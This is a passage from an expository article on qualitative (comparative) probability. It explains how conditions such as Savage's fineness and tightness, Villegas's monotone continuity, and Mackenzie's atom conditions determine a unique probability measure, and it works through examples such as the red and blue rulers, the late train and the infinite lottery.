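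3. Check that every heap is at least as likely as the n smallest slices together. Suppose the least likely heap were less likely than those n slices. Every other heap exceeds it by at most X, which is no more likely than the next slice up. So each of the n heaps would be less likely than the n + 1 smallest slices. But the n(n + 1) slices form n groups of n + 1, and each group is at least as likely as the n + 1 smallest. Adding up, all the heaps together would be less likely than all the slices together. Since both add up to S, this is impossible.
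4. Compare unions of heaps. The r likeliest heaps exceed the r least likely ones by at most r parts, each no more likely than X. Since r is less than n, these parts together are no more likely than the n smallest slices, and so no more likely than any single heap. Adding one more heap to the r least likely ones therefore makes up the difference. No r heaps are more likely than any r + 1, so the partition is almost uniform.

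For ten heaps, the construction needs 110 slices. The slices come from the absence of atoms, and the chips come from fineness. The heaps need not be equally likely, and the agent doesn't have to recognise any exact ties.

The two cases together prove the main result, that a fine relation has exactly one almost agreeing measure. An event's measure is Savage's limit if there are no atoms, and the fraction of the atoms that the event contains if there are.

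This result also fixes conditional probabilities, which the ranking of a finite set of events often leaves undetermined. Savage counts B as at least as likely as C given a non-null event D if B-and-D ≿ C-and-D. If the original relation is fine, so is the relation given D, so it too has exactly one almost agreeing measure. That measure must be P(B-and-D)/P(D), which is defined because P(D) is positive. P therefore also determines whether rain and a late train are independent, although Savage found no counterpart of independence for the comparisons themselves.

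Fineness leaves open whether P agrees with the ranking or only almost agrees, so theorems about agreement usually add another condition. Savage added tightness. *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* (2025) uses fineness and two other axioms, sliver nullity and knife continuity, to derive first tightness and then a unique measure.

### Why having no atoms is not enough

Fineness, which lets one cut S into small pieces, does not follow from the absence of atoms. Even if every non-null event divides into smaller non-null events, repeated cutting may never make the pieces as small as fineness requires.

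The red and blue rulers described earlier are one example. Laid end to end, they form the interval [0,2), with the red ruler as [0,1) and the blue one, which only breaks ties, as [1,2). The events are finite unions of intervals of the form [a,b). In Savage's version, every set of points is an event.

The relation has no atoms, because one can halve any interval on either ruler, and each half is non-null and less likely than the whole. It is also tight, meaning that if A ≻ B, one can add some non-null event to B, disjoint from it, without making it as likely as A. A short enough piece of whichever ruler decided the comparison is enough. But the relation isn't fine. The blue ruler [1,2) is non-null, and any event no more likely than it has zero length on the red ruler, so no finite number of such events can cover S.

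No probability agrees with this ranking, as explained earlier. But the pairs of red and blue lengths form an almost uniform partition for every n, so length on the red ruler is the only measure that almost agrees with it. A relation can therefore have a unique almost agreeing measure without being fine.

A ranking can also have a unique agreeing measure without being fine. In one of the four-state rankings discussed earlier, the only agreeing measure gives s₁ probability 1/2 and the other three states 1/6 each. That ranking isn't fine, because s₁ is more likely than s₂ and can't be divided into smaller events.

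In an atomless relation that isn't fine, an agreeing measure may exist without being unique. Wakker's (1993) *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* gives a simple example, pictured here as a train due at 12:30. The train will arrive after noon and no later than one o'clock. An agent gives probability 2/3 to it arriving exactly on time and spreads the remaining 1/3 evenly over the hour. The events are finite unions of time intervals that exclude their first moment and include their last, so "exactly at 12:30" is not an event. Every event that includes 12:30 also includes some time just before it, and removing part of that time leaves a slightly less likely event. The relation therefore has no atoms. But however one divides the hour into events, the one containing 12:30 has a probability above 2/3. So one can't divide the hour into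 events that are each no more likely than "by 12:15", and the relation isn't fine.

The agent's ranking puts every event that includes 12:30 above every event that doesn't, and otherwise ranks events by length. The ranking would be the same if the agent gave an exactly punctual train a probability of 3/4 instead of 2/3, or any other value from 1/2 up to but not including 1. "By 12:15" has probability 1/12 if that value is 2/3 and 1/16 if it is 3/4, and the ranking allows any probability for it above 0 and up to 1/8. An observer who knew the agent's whole ranking still couldn't tell which of these probabilities the agent gives it.

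Adding the event "exactly at 12:30" to the algebra would create an atom, but the problem doesn't depend on leaving such events out. Wakker constructs a second example in which every set of times is an event. The agent gives a weight of 2/3 to the train's arriving after noon but before any later time one could name. This mirrors the person who is convinced that the rainfall will exceed any figure, and the probability is again finitely but not countably additive. There are still no atoms, the relation isn't fine, and the weights 2/3 and 3/4 give the same ranking.

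Savage had run into the same difficulty. On his assumptions, every event contains a sub-event with any desired fraction of its probability. For countably additive measures, this requires only that the probability have no atoms. Nunke and Savage (1952), in *On the set of values of a nonatomic, finitely additive, finite measure*, showed that having no atoms is not enough when the measure is only finitely additive. The train example illustrates this, since no event in it has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Monotone continuity, a condition on shrinking sequences of events, would exclude the second train example, where the agent's confidence stays at 2/3 or more while the interval after noon shrinks to nothing.

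## Tightness: when the single probability reproduces every comparison

If an agent's ranking is fine, exactly one probability P almost agrees with it, but P may give equal numbers to two events that the agent ranks unequally. The red and blue rulers can illustrate an example from Savage. Suppose the agent now compares events by the total length they cover on both rulers, and breaks ties in favour of the event that covers more red. This ranking is fine because the rulers can be cut into arbitrarily short pieces. The only probability that almost agrees with it is an event's share of the total length, which gives each ruler probability 1/2. But the agent ranks the red ruler strictly above the blue one, because red wins the tie-break.

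This preference for red is so slight that if even a millionth of the red ruler is added to the blue one, the agent ranks the enlarged blue event above the whole red ruler. Savage's second condition, tightness, rules out preferences this slight.

### Almost equivalent events

Two events A and B are almost equivalent if adding any disjoint non-null event to either makes it at least as likely as the other. This always holds for the likelier event, so only the less likely one needs checking. A relation is tight if any two almost equivalent events are equally likely. So if an agent with a tight relation judges A strictly more likely than B, there is some non-null event, disjoint from B, that can be added to B while leaving it less likely than A.

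Savage's wording contains a small slip because it treats the two additions as a pair, one event added to A and another to B. If B is S, no non-null event is disjoint from B, so there are no pairs to check. Every event, even ∅, then counts as almost equivalent to S, and no ranking could be tight. Wakker avoids this by stating the two halves of the definition separately.

Niiniluoto showed that a tight relation never has atoms. Removing an atom α from S leaves an event less likely than S. Any non-null event added back to it must be part of α and therefore as likely as α, so adding it makes the result as likely as S. The smaller event and S are thus almost equivalent without being equally likely, which tightness rules out. On a fair die, for example, "any number but six" is almost equivalent to S but less likely, so the ranking is not tight, even though a probability reproduces it perfectly.

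### Wakker's theorem

Wakker proved that a fine relation has an agreeing measure exactly when it is tight or contains an atom. If it contains an atom, S consists of equally likely atoms and perhaps some null events, and the measure that counts atoms agrees. If it has no atoms, let P be its unique almost agreeing measure. As explained earlier, P gives every non-null event a positive probability.

1. Every non-null event contains non-null events of arbitrarily small probability. Since there are no atoms, one can divide the event into two non-null parts and keep the less likely part, which has at most half the probability. Repeating this makes the probability as small as one likes.
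2. If P(A) is greater than P(B), the two events are not almost equivalent. The part of A outside B has a probability of at least P(A) − P(B), so by step 1 it contains a non-null event G with a probability smaller than this difference. G is disjoint from B, and P(B-or-G) is still less than P(A). P never reverses a judgement, so A ≻ B-or-G.
3. If A and B are not almost equivalent, their probabilities differ. Suppose one can add a non-null event G to B and leave it less likely than A. Then P(B) + P(G) is at most P(A), and P(G) is positive, so P(B) is less than P(A).
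4. By steps 2 and 3, two events are almost equivalent exactly when P gives them the same number. If the relation is tight, events with the same number are therefore equally likely. P already respects every other comparison, so it agrees.
5. Conversely, suppose some probability agrees. It also almost agrees, so it must be P. Almost equivalent events have the same number by step 2, and because P agrees, the agent judges them equally likely. The relation is therefore tight.

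Without fineness, an atomless relation with an agreeing measure must still be tight, but a tight relation may have no agreeing measure, or many. The table shows how fineness and tightness combine in examples from this and earlier sections.

| Ranking | Fine | Tight | Almost agreeing measures | Agreeing measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcs of a dial, by length | Yes | Yes | One | One |
| Fair die | Yes | No | One | One |
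| Rulers, by total length, then red | Yes | No | One | None |
| Rulers, by red length, then blue | No | Yes | One | None |
| Train that is probably exactly on time | No | Yes | Infinitely many | Infinitely many |
| Four states with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | No | No | One | One |

Fineness and tightness together guarantee a unique agreeing measure, but the die and the four-state ranking have one without being tight.

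### Wakker's counterexample

In Savage's example of a fine ranking that isn't tight, every set of points is an event. Wakker constructed a similar ranking on a much smaller event algebra and used it to refute several published claims.

The states are the numbers in [0,1). The events are finite unions of intervals [a,b) whose endpoints are rational or √2/4 (about 0.354). Longer events are more likely. If two events have the same length, the one with more of its length in the left half, [0,1/2), is more likely.

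This ranking satisfies the four axioms. Additivity holds because adding an event disjoint from both events being compared increases their total lengths by the same amount, and their lengths in the left half by the same amount.

Every non-empty event contains an interval, so only ∅ is null. The ordering is also fine, because for any non-null event B, one can cut [0,1) into enough equal intervals that each is shorter than B and therefore less likely. There are no atoms, because every non-empty event contains a shorter interval.

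But the ranking isn't tight. The two halves [0,1/2) and [1/2,1) have the same length, and the tie-break ranks the left half as more likely. Adding any non-empty event to the right half makes it longer than the left half, and so more likely. The halves are therefore almost equivalent but not equally likely.

Wakker's theorem now implies that no probability agrees with the ranking. We can also prove this directly. If we cut each half into n equal intervals and pair them in order, left with right, all n pairs have the same total length and the same length in the left half, so the agent judges them equally likely. An agreeing measure P would have to give each pair probability 1/n, and so at most 1/n to E, the left-hand interval of one pair. The right half together with E is longer than the left half, so P(left half) would be less than P(right half) + 1/n. This holds for every n, so P(left half)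 could not exceed P(right half). But the agent ranks the left half higher, so P does not agree with the ranking.

### What changes without infinite unions

This proof does not use the endpoint √2/4, which Wakker included to test a different claim. Savage had proved that if a relation is fine, one can divide any event into two almost equivalent parts, and hence into two parts of equal probability. His proof uses infinite unions, as does his proof that an event B contains sub-events with any desired fraction of its probability. To find half of B, he constructs two growing sequences of events inside B, with the events in one disjoint from those in the other. The nth event in each sequence has probability within 1/n of P(B)/2. Let C be the union of the first sequence and D the union of the second. C contains every event in its sequence, so P(C) is at least P(B)/2, and likewise for D. Since C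 and D are disjoint parts of B, each must have exactly half of B's probability. The argument works even if P is only finitely additive, but it requires C and D to be events.

In Wakker's algebra they may not be. The length of an event is the sum of its right endpoints minus the sum of its left endpoints. If one writes the event as separate intervals with gaps between them, √2/4 is an endpoint at most once. So every length is either rational or a rational number plus or minus √2/4. Half of [0,√2/4) would have length √2/8, which has neither form because √2 is irrational. Intervals [0,q) with rational q can approach this length from below, but their union isn't in the algebra.

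The range of the measure, the set of values it takes, therefore depends on the collection of events. On a sigma-algebra, the agreeing measure of a fine and tight relation takes every value from 0 to 1. On an event algebra it may skip some values, but Marinacci (1993), in *On the Ranges of Baire and Borel Measures*, proved that its range is dense, so it takes values arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1. This follows from the almost uniform partitions. Each piece of such a partition has a probability of at most 2/n, so joining the pieces one at a time raises the total from 0 to 1 in steps no larger than that. The gaps don't affect uniqueness, since Savage's measuring procedure needs only upper and lower bounds that converge.

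Savage had warned that countable unions seemed essential to some of his theorems, but several later writers applied them to event algebras anyway. The first of two rounds of corrections came from Niiniluoto, who found that Savage's own proof needed repair. One problem appears with a fair die, which counts as fine under the definition in Savage's first edition. By his theorem on fine relations, almost equivalent events should then have equal probability. On a die, ∅ and "six" are almost equivalent, because every non-null event is at least as likely as "six", but their probabilities are 0 and 1/6. Niiniluoto's results separate rankings with atoms from those without.

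Wakker then found that Niiniluoto, like Terrence Fine in *Theories of Probability* (1973), had relied on the claim that events can be divided into almost equivalent halves. This claim is true for sigma-algebras, but the interval [0,√2/4) refutes it for event algebras in general. Fine's book and a survey by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky also made a claim about how a condition Luce used in 1967 relates to Savage's, and that claim too holds for sigma-algebras but not for event algebras in general. Luce's condition requires, roughly, that if A and B are disjoint, A ≻ C and B ≿ D, then some event as likely as A-or-B contains disjoint events as likely as C and D. This can fail even when the ranking is fine and tight. Suppose one drops the tie-break and ranks Wakker's events by length alone. The ranking is then fine and tight, and length agrees with it. Let A and B be the two halves, and let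 C and D both be [0,√2/4). Any event of exactly that length must include the points just to the left of √2/4, so no two such events are disjoint.

A further mistake concerned de Finetti and Koopman. Niiniluoto, and Krantz and his co-authors in their survey, held that an agreeing measure exists if S can be divided into n equally likely events for every n and a further condition excludes infinitely small events. In Wakker's example, the paired intervals provide these divisions and the only null event is ∅, yet no probability agrees with the comparisons. The claim also fails on sigma-algebras, since one can pair red and blue lengths in the same way on Savage's rulers.

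### Savage's small-event condition

Savage combined fineness and tightness into a single equivalent condition. If B is more likely than A, one can divide S into finitely many pieces so small that adding any one of them to A still gives an event less likely than B. He calls the equivalence easy to prove, and the proof works on any event algebra.

Suppose the small-event condition holds. For any non-null B, taking A to be ∅ in the condition gives a division of S into pieces that are each less likely than B, so the relation is fine. To show that it is tight, let A be less likely than B and take the pieces that the condition provides. The part of S outside A is non-null, since otherwise A would be as likely as S. So at least one piece has a non-null part outside A. The union of A and that part is still less likely than B, so A and B are not almost equivalent.

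Suppose the relation is fine and tight, and A is less likely than B. By tightness, there is a non-null event G, disjoint from A, such that A-or-G is still less likely than B. By fineness, we can cut S into pieces that are each no more likely than G. The union of A with any one of these pieces is no more likely than A-or-G, so it is also less likely than B.

Savage meant his coin argument, described earlier for fineness, to support this combined condition. He thought that if you would rather stake a gain on B than on A, adding to A any one sequence of outcomes from sufficiently many coin tosses would not change your mind.

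Savage found the condition easier to accept than the equal pieces that de Finetti and Koopman had assumed, though he acknowledged that it was logically stronger. Villegas, in *On Qualitative Probability σ-Algebras*, credits him with showing that their strong assumption was unnecessary. It is unnecessary in the sense that one need not assume equal pieces separately, but on a sigma-algebra their existence follows from Savage's condition anyway. On an algebra that is not a sigma-algebra, they may not exist. For example, if the events are finite unions of intervals whose endpoints are halves, quarters, eighths and so on, ranking them by length is both fine and tight. But one can't divide [0,1) into three equally likely events, because no event has length 1/3.

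The small-event condition requires infinitely many states, since a finite space always has atoms. *On rereading Savage* (2021) gives the minimum as a countable infinity, meaning that one could number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on. Wakker's 1993 note gives an example with countably many states in which every set of states is an event. The states are the rational numbers above 0 and up to 1, and each interval's probability is its length. Each state has probability 0, so the measure is finitely but not countably additive.

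### A requirement of rationality or a convenience?

The four basic axioms restrict how an agent may rank the events under consideration. Tightness also requires certain small events to exist. In *The Measurement of Belief*, Suppes says that structural axioms of this sort cannot be regarded as axioms of pure rationality. The example of the fair die supports his view. Someone who considers only the outcomes of one roll violates tightness, even though giving each face probability 1/6 reproduces all of her comparisons. She could satisfy tightness by also considering coin tosses, but she makes no mistake by leaving them out.

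A defender of tightness can reply that this concerns only agents who have too few events. In a fine relation without atoms, small events are already available, and tightness fails only because some preference is so slight that adding any of them to the less favoured event would overturn it. Suppose an agent would rather stake a prize on the red ruler than on the blue one, but would switch if blue also won whenever a fair coin landed heads forty times in a row. That adds a chance of less than one in a trillion, and she would switch for any other added chance, however small. It is therefore doubtful that she would "definitely rather" stake a gain on red, which is how Savage describes the preferences he has in mind.

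The agent is coherent even though this makes her preference look idle, because her ranking satisfies finite cancellation. If two lists of events are balanced, they have the same combined length, so if no event in the first list is shorter than its partner in the second, none can be longer. Every pair then ties on total length, and by the same reasoning every pair ties on red length. So she can't favour every gamble in a package that pays nothing overall. In a finite space, Scott's theorem would then guarantee an agreeing measure. Wakker shows that on an infinite event algebra, finite cancellation guarantees only an almost agreeing measure.

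An observer also could not expose the violation with a finite number of questions, because only the complete, infinite ranking is incompatible with every probability. If the observer asks only about events made of whole hundredths of each ruler, a probability that gives the red ruler 0.5025 and the blue one 0.4975, spread evenly along each, reproduces all of the agent's answers. Red's advantage decides every tie but is too small to reverse any difference in total length. If the observer asks about finer divisions, a smaller advantage works.

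One could represent even the complete ranking by giving red an infinitely small advantage. Some theories of belief allow such differences for other reasons. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* objects that Savage's theory doesn't allow an event to be null relative to another null event, and cites Blume and co-authors (1991), who proposed probability structures with infinitely small values. *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (2016) also allows some events to be infinitely less likely than others. But it keeps fineness and tightness for the ranking conditional on each non-empty event, so each of these rankings has its own agreeing measure.

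Tightness is therefore better understood as a condition for measuring likelihood with real numbers than as a requirement of rationality. Anyone who already believes that rational comparisons must match a real-valued probability should require fine, atomless rankings to be tight. But using tightness to argue for that belief would be circular.

On a sigma-algebra, the small-event condition implies range convexity: every event contains sub-events with every probability between zero and its own. In *Range Convexity and Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Ghirardato and Marinacci (2000) found that assuming this property places unexpected restrictions on models of people who are averse to ambiguity, meaning they prefer bets with known odds. An assumption that only helps with measurement in Savage's theory can therefore exclude some patterns of preference in a theory that drops additivity.

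## Countable additivity, atoms and other routes to a unique probability

Fineness and tightness guarantee a unique agreeing measure, but it may be only finitely additive, as in Wakker's example with the rational numbers as states. In 1964 Villegas introduced a condition on comparisons that ensures the measure is countably additive. On a sigma-algebra without atoms, this condition also guarantees a unique agreeing measure without assuming fineness and tightness.

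### Monotone continuity

Monotone continuity requires that if events B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on each contain the next, and all are at least as likely as A, then their intersection is also at least as likely as A. Wakker's ranking of sets of rational numbers violates this. Suppose the states are numbered and Bₙ contains all but the first n. Each Bₙ is as likely as S, because every single state is null, but their intersection is empty and therefore less likely than S.

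Villegas proved that an agreeing measure P on a sigma-algebra is countably additive if and only if the ranking is monotonely continuous. If P is countably additive and the sets Bₙ are decreasing, P(Bₙ) converges to the probability of their intersection, so if no P(Bₙ) is below P(A), the limit isn't either. For the converse, it is enough to show that P(Bₙ) converges to 0 whenever the Bₙ decrease to ∅. Suppose instead that P(Bₙ) never falls below some positive number ε. Because the Bₙ are decreasing, the differences Bₙ \ Bₙ₊₁ are disjoint.

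1. If infinitely many slices have positive probability, some slice D has a positive probability smaller than ε, since the slices can't add up to more than 1. Every Bₙ is then more likely than D, so by monotone continuity ∅ is at least as likely as D. This is impossible, because P agrees with the ranking and P(D) is positive.
2. If only finitely many slices have positive probability, then from some event Bₖ onwards the B's all have the same probability. They are all as likely as Bₖ, so ∅ is at least as likely as Bₖ, which is impossible for the same reason.

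Monotone continuity doesn't guarantee that an agreeing measure exists. In a finite space every shrinking sequence of events eventually stops shrinking, so the ranking of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, which no measure agrees with, is monotonely continuous. By Villegas's second theorem, if a ranking on a sigma-algebra is monotonely continuous and also has no atoms, exactly one measure agrees with it, and this measure is countably additive.

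### Why no likelihood is infinitely small

Monotone continuity implies that infinitely many disjoint events can't all be at least as likely as the same non-null event G. Suppose they were, and let Tₙ be the union of the events from the nth onwards. Each Tₙ is at least as likely as G. No state belongs to more than one of the events, so the sets Tₙ shrink to ∅. By monotone continuity, ∅ would then be at least as likely as G, which contradicts G being non-null.

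If there are also no atoms, this makes the ranking both fine and tight.

1. Cut slices from a non-null event as in Wakker's construction, setting the likelier part aside each time, but without ever stopping. The slices are disjoint, and each is at least as likely as what remains at that stage. So the remainders shrink to a null event, since otherwise infinitely many disjoint events would be at least as likely as their non-null intersection.
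2. For tightness, let A be more likely than B, and suppose that adding any disjoint non-null event to B made it at least as likely as A. Apply step 1 to the states outside B. B together with any of the remainders is at least as likely as A, so by monotone continuity B together with their null intersection is too. But then B would be at least as likely as A.
3. For fineness, take any non-null G and keep cutting parts exactly as likely as G out of S until what is left is less likely than G. Infinite unions make these exact cuts possible. The parts are disjoint, so there can be only finitely many.

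The condition excludes both problem rankings of the red and blue rulers. If red length comes first and blue length only breaks ties, every stretch [0,1/n) of the red ruler is more likely than the whole blue ruler. But these stretches shrink to a single point, which is null and therefore less likely than the blue ruler. If total length comes first and red length breaks ties, the blue ruler together with [0,1/n) is more likely than the red ruler for every n. But in the limit only the blue ruler and one red point remain, and the agent ranks them below the red ruler.

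### The case for and against monotone continuity

Mackenzie quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who called the condition a "harmless simplification almost inevitable in the formalization of any real-life problem". He also lists arguments that rational beliefs must be countably additive. An agent whose beliefs are not can be open to a money pump (a series of trades that is certain to lose money) and may fail to prefer an option that gives better chances of good outcomes.

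Monotone continuity excludes some opinions that are hard to dismiss. One example, which DiBella considers in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, is a lottery with infinitely many equally likely tickets, which de Finetti thought coherent. DiBella uses an upward form of the condition: if A is at least as likely as every event in a growing sequence, it is at least as likely as their union. *Binary Relations in Mathematical Economics* (2020) proves that several versions of the condition are equivalent for complete, additive rankings on a sigma-algebra.

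The tickets are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Tickets 2 to n + 1 are as likely as tickets 1 to n, so "any ticket but 1" is at least as likely as tickets 1 to n, for every n. By the upward form, it is at least as likely as the whole lottery. By additivity, ∅ is then at least as likely as ticket 1, so every ticket is null. Any finite number of tickets is therefore null, and by the upward form so is the whole lottery, which contradicts non-triviality.

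For a dart that lands at random on the interval from 0 to 1, a similar argument makes each point null, but no sequence of points covers the interval, so no contradiction follows. DiBella still thinks that anyone who rejects the infinite lottery for violating countable additivity should also have doubts about the dart, because an impossible event shouldn't count as at least as likely as a possible one. He argues that if "the dart hits 0.2" is as likely as ∅, then "the dart misses 0.2" is as likely as S. The agent should be certain of S, and so of anything in which she should be at least as confident. She should therefore be certain that the dart will miss 0.2, although it might hit it.

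The last inference is questionable because, if we infer likelihood from bets, a tie with S means only that the agent wouldn't give up anything to exchange one bet for the other. She can be indifferent without being certain. Monotone continuity is therefore acceptable if "null" means "too unlikely to affect a bet", but not if it means "impossible".

Villegas also proved that any fine and tight ranking can be extended to a monotonely continuous one, and concluded that assuming monotone continuity loses no generality. If the example with rational numbers is restricted to intervals, the irrational numbers can be added as further states without changing any interval's length, and length on the real numbers is countably additive. Mackenzie reports that Stinchcombe (1997) took a failure of countable additivity as a sign that the state space is misspecified. This reading is less convincing for the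 infinite lottery, where the added states would not correspond to any ticket.

Villegas's theorems also require the events to form a sigma-algebra. Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on "Small" Domains*, objects that a sigma-algebra built from simple events, such as the results of finitely many coin tosses, often contains very complex events. An agent may be unable or unwilling to think about all of these, let alone rank them. The problem is worse if every set of states is an event, as in Savage's theory. Mackenzie notes that if there are as many states as real numbers, the existence of an atomless, countably additive measure on all sets of states is inconsistent with the continuum hypothesis. This hypothesis is a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

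### Allowing atoms

Many ordinary beliefs involve atoms. A forecaster who gives "no rain" a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 smoothly over all positive amounts has one atom, so Villegas's second theorem doesn't apply. The ranking isn't fine either, because "no rain" can't be cut into smaller pieces. Mackenzie's 2019 paper gives two conditions that can each replace "no atoms". With monotone continuity on a sigma-algebra, either one guarantees a unique agreeing measure, which is countably additive.

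The first condition, unlikely atoms, requires that some event containing no atoms be at least as likely as its complement. The forecaster satisfies it because "some rain" contains no atoms and has probability 0.6. If she gave "no rain" a probability of 0.7, the condition would fail and her ranking would not determine a unique probability. As with the train that is probably exactly on time, any probability for "no rain" above 1/2 and below 1 would give the same ranking.

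The proof assigns probabilities to other events by comparing them with parts of the atom-free event, "some rain". Villegas's theorem fixes the relative probabilities of these parts. Since "no rain" is no more likely than "some rain", some part of "some rain" is exactly as likely as "no rain". In the example this part has two thirds of the probability of "some rain", so "no rain" does too, which gives 0.4 for "no rain" and 0.6 for "some rain". Every atom is assigned a number in the same way. To check that the resulting measure agrees with the ranking, Mackenzie takes any two events and repeatedly modifies the pair, without changing which is likelier or which has the higher number, until it is obvious that the two comparisons agree.

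The second condition, third-order atom-swarming, also covers spaces made up entirely of atoms. Each atom must have a finite or infinite sequence of disjoint, less likely events that divides into three groups, each with a union at least as likely as the atom. Suppose someone tosses a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads until it lands heads, and the states are the possible numbers of tails before that. The states then have probabilities 1/4, 3/16, 9/64 and so on. The states after any given one have exactly three times its probability in total, which is just enough for the three groups.

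If the chance of heads is 2/3, the probabilities are 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, and the states after any given one together have only half its probability. The condition fails, and again the ranking fits many measures. Of two different sets of states, the likelier is the one that contains the smallest number not in both. This rule gives the same ranking for any chance of heads above 1/2 and below 1.

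The condition also fails for a fair coin, because the later states are together only as likely as the given one. But these equalities still determine the probabilities. "No tails" is as likely as all the later states together, so it must have probability 1/2, "one tail" must have probability 1/4, and so on. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. Mackenzie conjectured that one group is enough instead of three. This conjecture would cover the fair coin and imply both of his theorems.

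Neither of his two conditions implies the other. An atom with probability above 1/4 can't have three such groups, since less than 3/4 remains outside it, so the forecaster who gives "no rain" a probability of 0.4 satisfies only the first condition. The coin with a 1/4 chance of heads satisfies only the second, because its only atom-free event is ∅.

When there are only atoms, the proof has to construct its own scale by halving events. If two disjoint events are equally likely, each must have half the probability of their union. To halve S in the example with a 1/4 chance of heads, go through the states in order and add each one to a set unless that would make the set more likely than its complement. The states with 0 and 1 tails are added, for a total of 7/16. Adding any of the states with 2, 3 or 4 tails would bring the total above 1/2, so they are left out, but the state with 5 tails is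 added and raises the total to about 0.497. Continuing indefinitely gives exactly 1/2, because the remaining states always have enough probability to make up the shortfall. Repeated halving gives events with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which determine all the other probabilities. Constructing the halves requires only two groups per atom, but Mackenzie needs the third to show that the resulting numbers add up correctly.

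### Solvability and smaller families of events

Another way to get a scale is to assume that the ranking is solvable, meaning that for any two disjoint events, one contains a part exactly as likely as the other. Chew and Sagi (2005), in *Event Exchangeability*, base the ranking on preferences. They call two disjoint events exchangeable if the agent doesn't mind swapping their prizes, and treat exchangeable events as equally likely. They assume that for any two disjoint events, one contains a part exchangeable with the other, that there is no infinite sequence of disjoint non-null events in which each is exchangeable with the next, and that adding a non-null event to one of two exchangeable events makes it strictly more likely than the other. These assumptions yield a unique, finitely additive agreeing measure on any event algebra.

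Solvability requires all atoms to be equally likely, and if there are any, S consists of finitely many of them, apart from null events. This rules out the forecaster's "no rain", which has no part as likely as an amount range with probability 0.3. Solvability also excludes some rankings that Savage's conditions allow. In Wakker's algebra of intervals whose endpoints are rational or √2/4, the ranking of events by length is fine and tight. But it violates solvability, because [√2/4,1) is longer than [0,√2/4) and has no part of the same length as [0,√2/4).

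In *The Likelihood Method for Decision Under Uncertainty* (2005), Abdellaoui and Wakker also replace Savage's small-event condition with a form of solvability adapted from Luce. They allow event families that aren't algebras and measures that skip some values between 0 and 1. According to Mackenzie, any atoms must again be finite in number and equally likely.

Kopylov explains why an algebra may be too strong a requirement. An urn contains 100 balls, each blue, green, red or yellow. The agent knows only that 60 are blue or green and that 60 are blue or yellow. She can therefore give "blue or green" and "blue or yellow" a probability of 0.6 each, and their complements 0.4 each. But the intersection of the first two events is "blue", and the number of blue balls could be anything from 20 to 60. The events with known probabilities are not closed under intersection, so they don't form an algebra.

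They do form a mosaic, which is a family of events that contains S, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any two pieces of a finite partition of S into members. Kopylov restricts Savage's axioms to the events in a mosaic and obtains a unique probability on it. His version of the small-event condition requires that, for any finite list of events in the mosaic, the intersections of the small pieces with those events also belong to the mosaic. He motivates this by adding coin tosses that are independent of those events. For example, if "blue or green" has probability 0.6, then "blue or green, and heads" should have probability 0.3. The theorem doesn't assign probabilities to events outside the mosaic, such as "blue", or restrict how the agent bets on them.

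### Asking the agent to compare more

One can also extend the ranking to more events instead of restricting it. In the horse race, the ranking alone left a range of probabilities for each horse, but comparisons with the spinner used earlier to measure the chance of rain can determine exact values. If the agent judges a's victory as likely as the spinner landing in an arc of 150 degrees, b's as likely as an arc of 120 and c's as likely as an arc of 90, the probabilities must be 5/12, 1/3 and 1/4.

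This requires the agent to compare the race with an unrelated device and to rank mixed events, such as "a wins or the spinner stops in the left half", consistently with the axioms. Even then, equal arcs guarantee only almost agreement. Anscombe and Aumann (1963) instead included lotteries with stated odds among the prizes. Their agent has to accept those odds and rank options whose prizes are lottery tickets.

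Suppes and Zanotti (1976), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence of a Unique Measure Strictly Agreeing*, with a comparative likelihood relation, add no device. They extend the ranking from events to sums of events. The indicator function of A is 1 if A occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so A + B counts how many of the two events occur, and 3A is 3 if A occurs and 0 otherwise. To judge X ≿ Y for two such sums is to judge that the expected value of X is at least that of Y. The extended ranking must satisfy five axioms:

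1. It is complete and transitive.
2. S ≻ ∅.
3. Every sum is at least as high as ∅.
4. X ≿ Y exactly when X + Z ≿ Y + Z, for any sum Z.
5. If X ≻ Y, then for any Z and W there is a whole number n such that nX + Z ≿ nY + W. Enough repetitions of an advantage make up for any fixed handicap.

An agreeing measure exists if and only if one can extend the ranking of events to sums so that it satisfies these axioms. This holds for finite and infinite spaces, with or without atoms. Unlike ordinary additivity, the fourth axiom doesn't require any events to be disjoint, so it excludes the ranking of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, whose four comparisons would make a sum rank strictly above itself. The fifth axiom excludes infinitely small likelihoods. For example, if red length is compared first, no number of copies of the blue ruler ranks as high as the red one.

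The proof measures sums the way one measures rods by laying them end to end. A standard theorem of measurement shows that each sum can be assigned a number so that combining sums adds their numbers, and that only the unit is arbitrary. Setting the number for S to 1 fixes the unit, and the numbers for single events are then their probabilities. In the horse race, if the agent judges 12 copies of "a wins" equal to 5 copies of S, "a wins" must have probability 5/12.

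Each way of extending the ranking determines a unique measure, but a ranking that agrees with many measures has a different extension for each of them. The original ranking of the horses doesn't determine how 12 copies of "a wins" compare with 5 copies of S, so the agent has to supply this judgement.

Suppes and Zanotti argue that people make such judgements naturally. A travel agent might compare how many customers in a group will go to Hawaii with how many will go to Acapulco. A traveller choosing between two places for the weekend might compare sunny weather plus warm weather at one with the same sum at the other. They stress that this comparison is of beliefs and doesn't depend on how much the traveller values sun or warmth. The examples are plausible, but they involve small sums of different events. Judging that 12 copies of "a wins" equal 5 copies of S is nearly the same as stating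 that a has a 5/12 probability of winning.

### Dropping non-negativity

All these results assume that no event is less likely than the impossible event, ∅. Mackenzie (2025), in *Subjective inference*, drops this axiom to study how an agent ranks events by how much a new clue supports them, rather than by how likely they are. If the clue counts against an event, that event ranks below ∅.

Suppose market prices imply a 77% chance that a champion archer's arrow hits the bullseye, and an agent agrees. She then notices that the champion is drunk and lowers her estimate to 25%. If she cares only about expected profit, a security that pays $1 if the arrow misses is now worth 52 cents more to her than it costs, and one that pays $1 if it hits is worth 52 cents less. A security on S is worth exactly its price. An observer can infer the direction in which her beliefs have changed from how she ranks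 securities at current prices.

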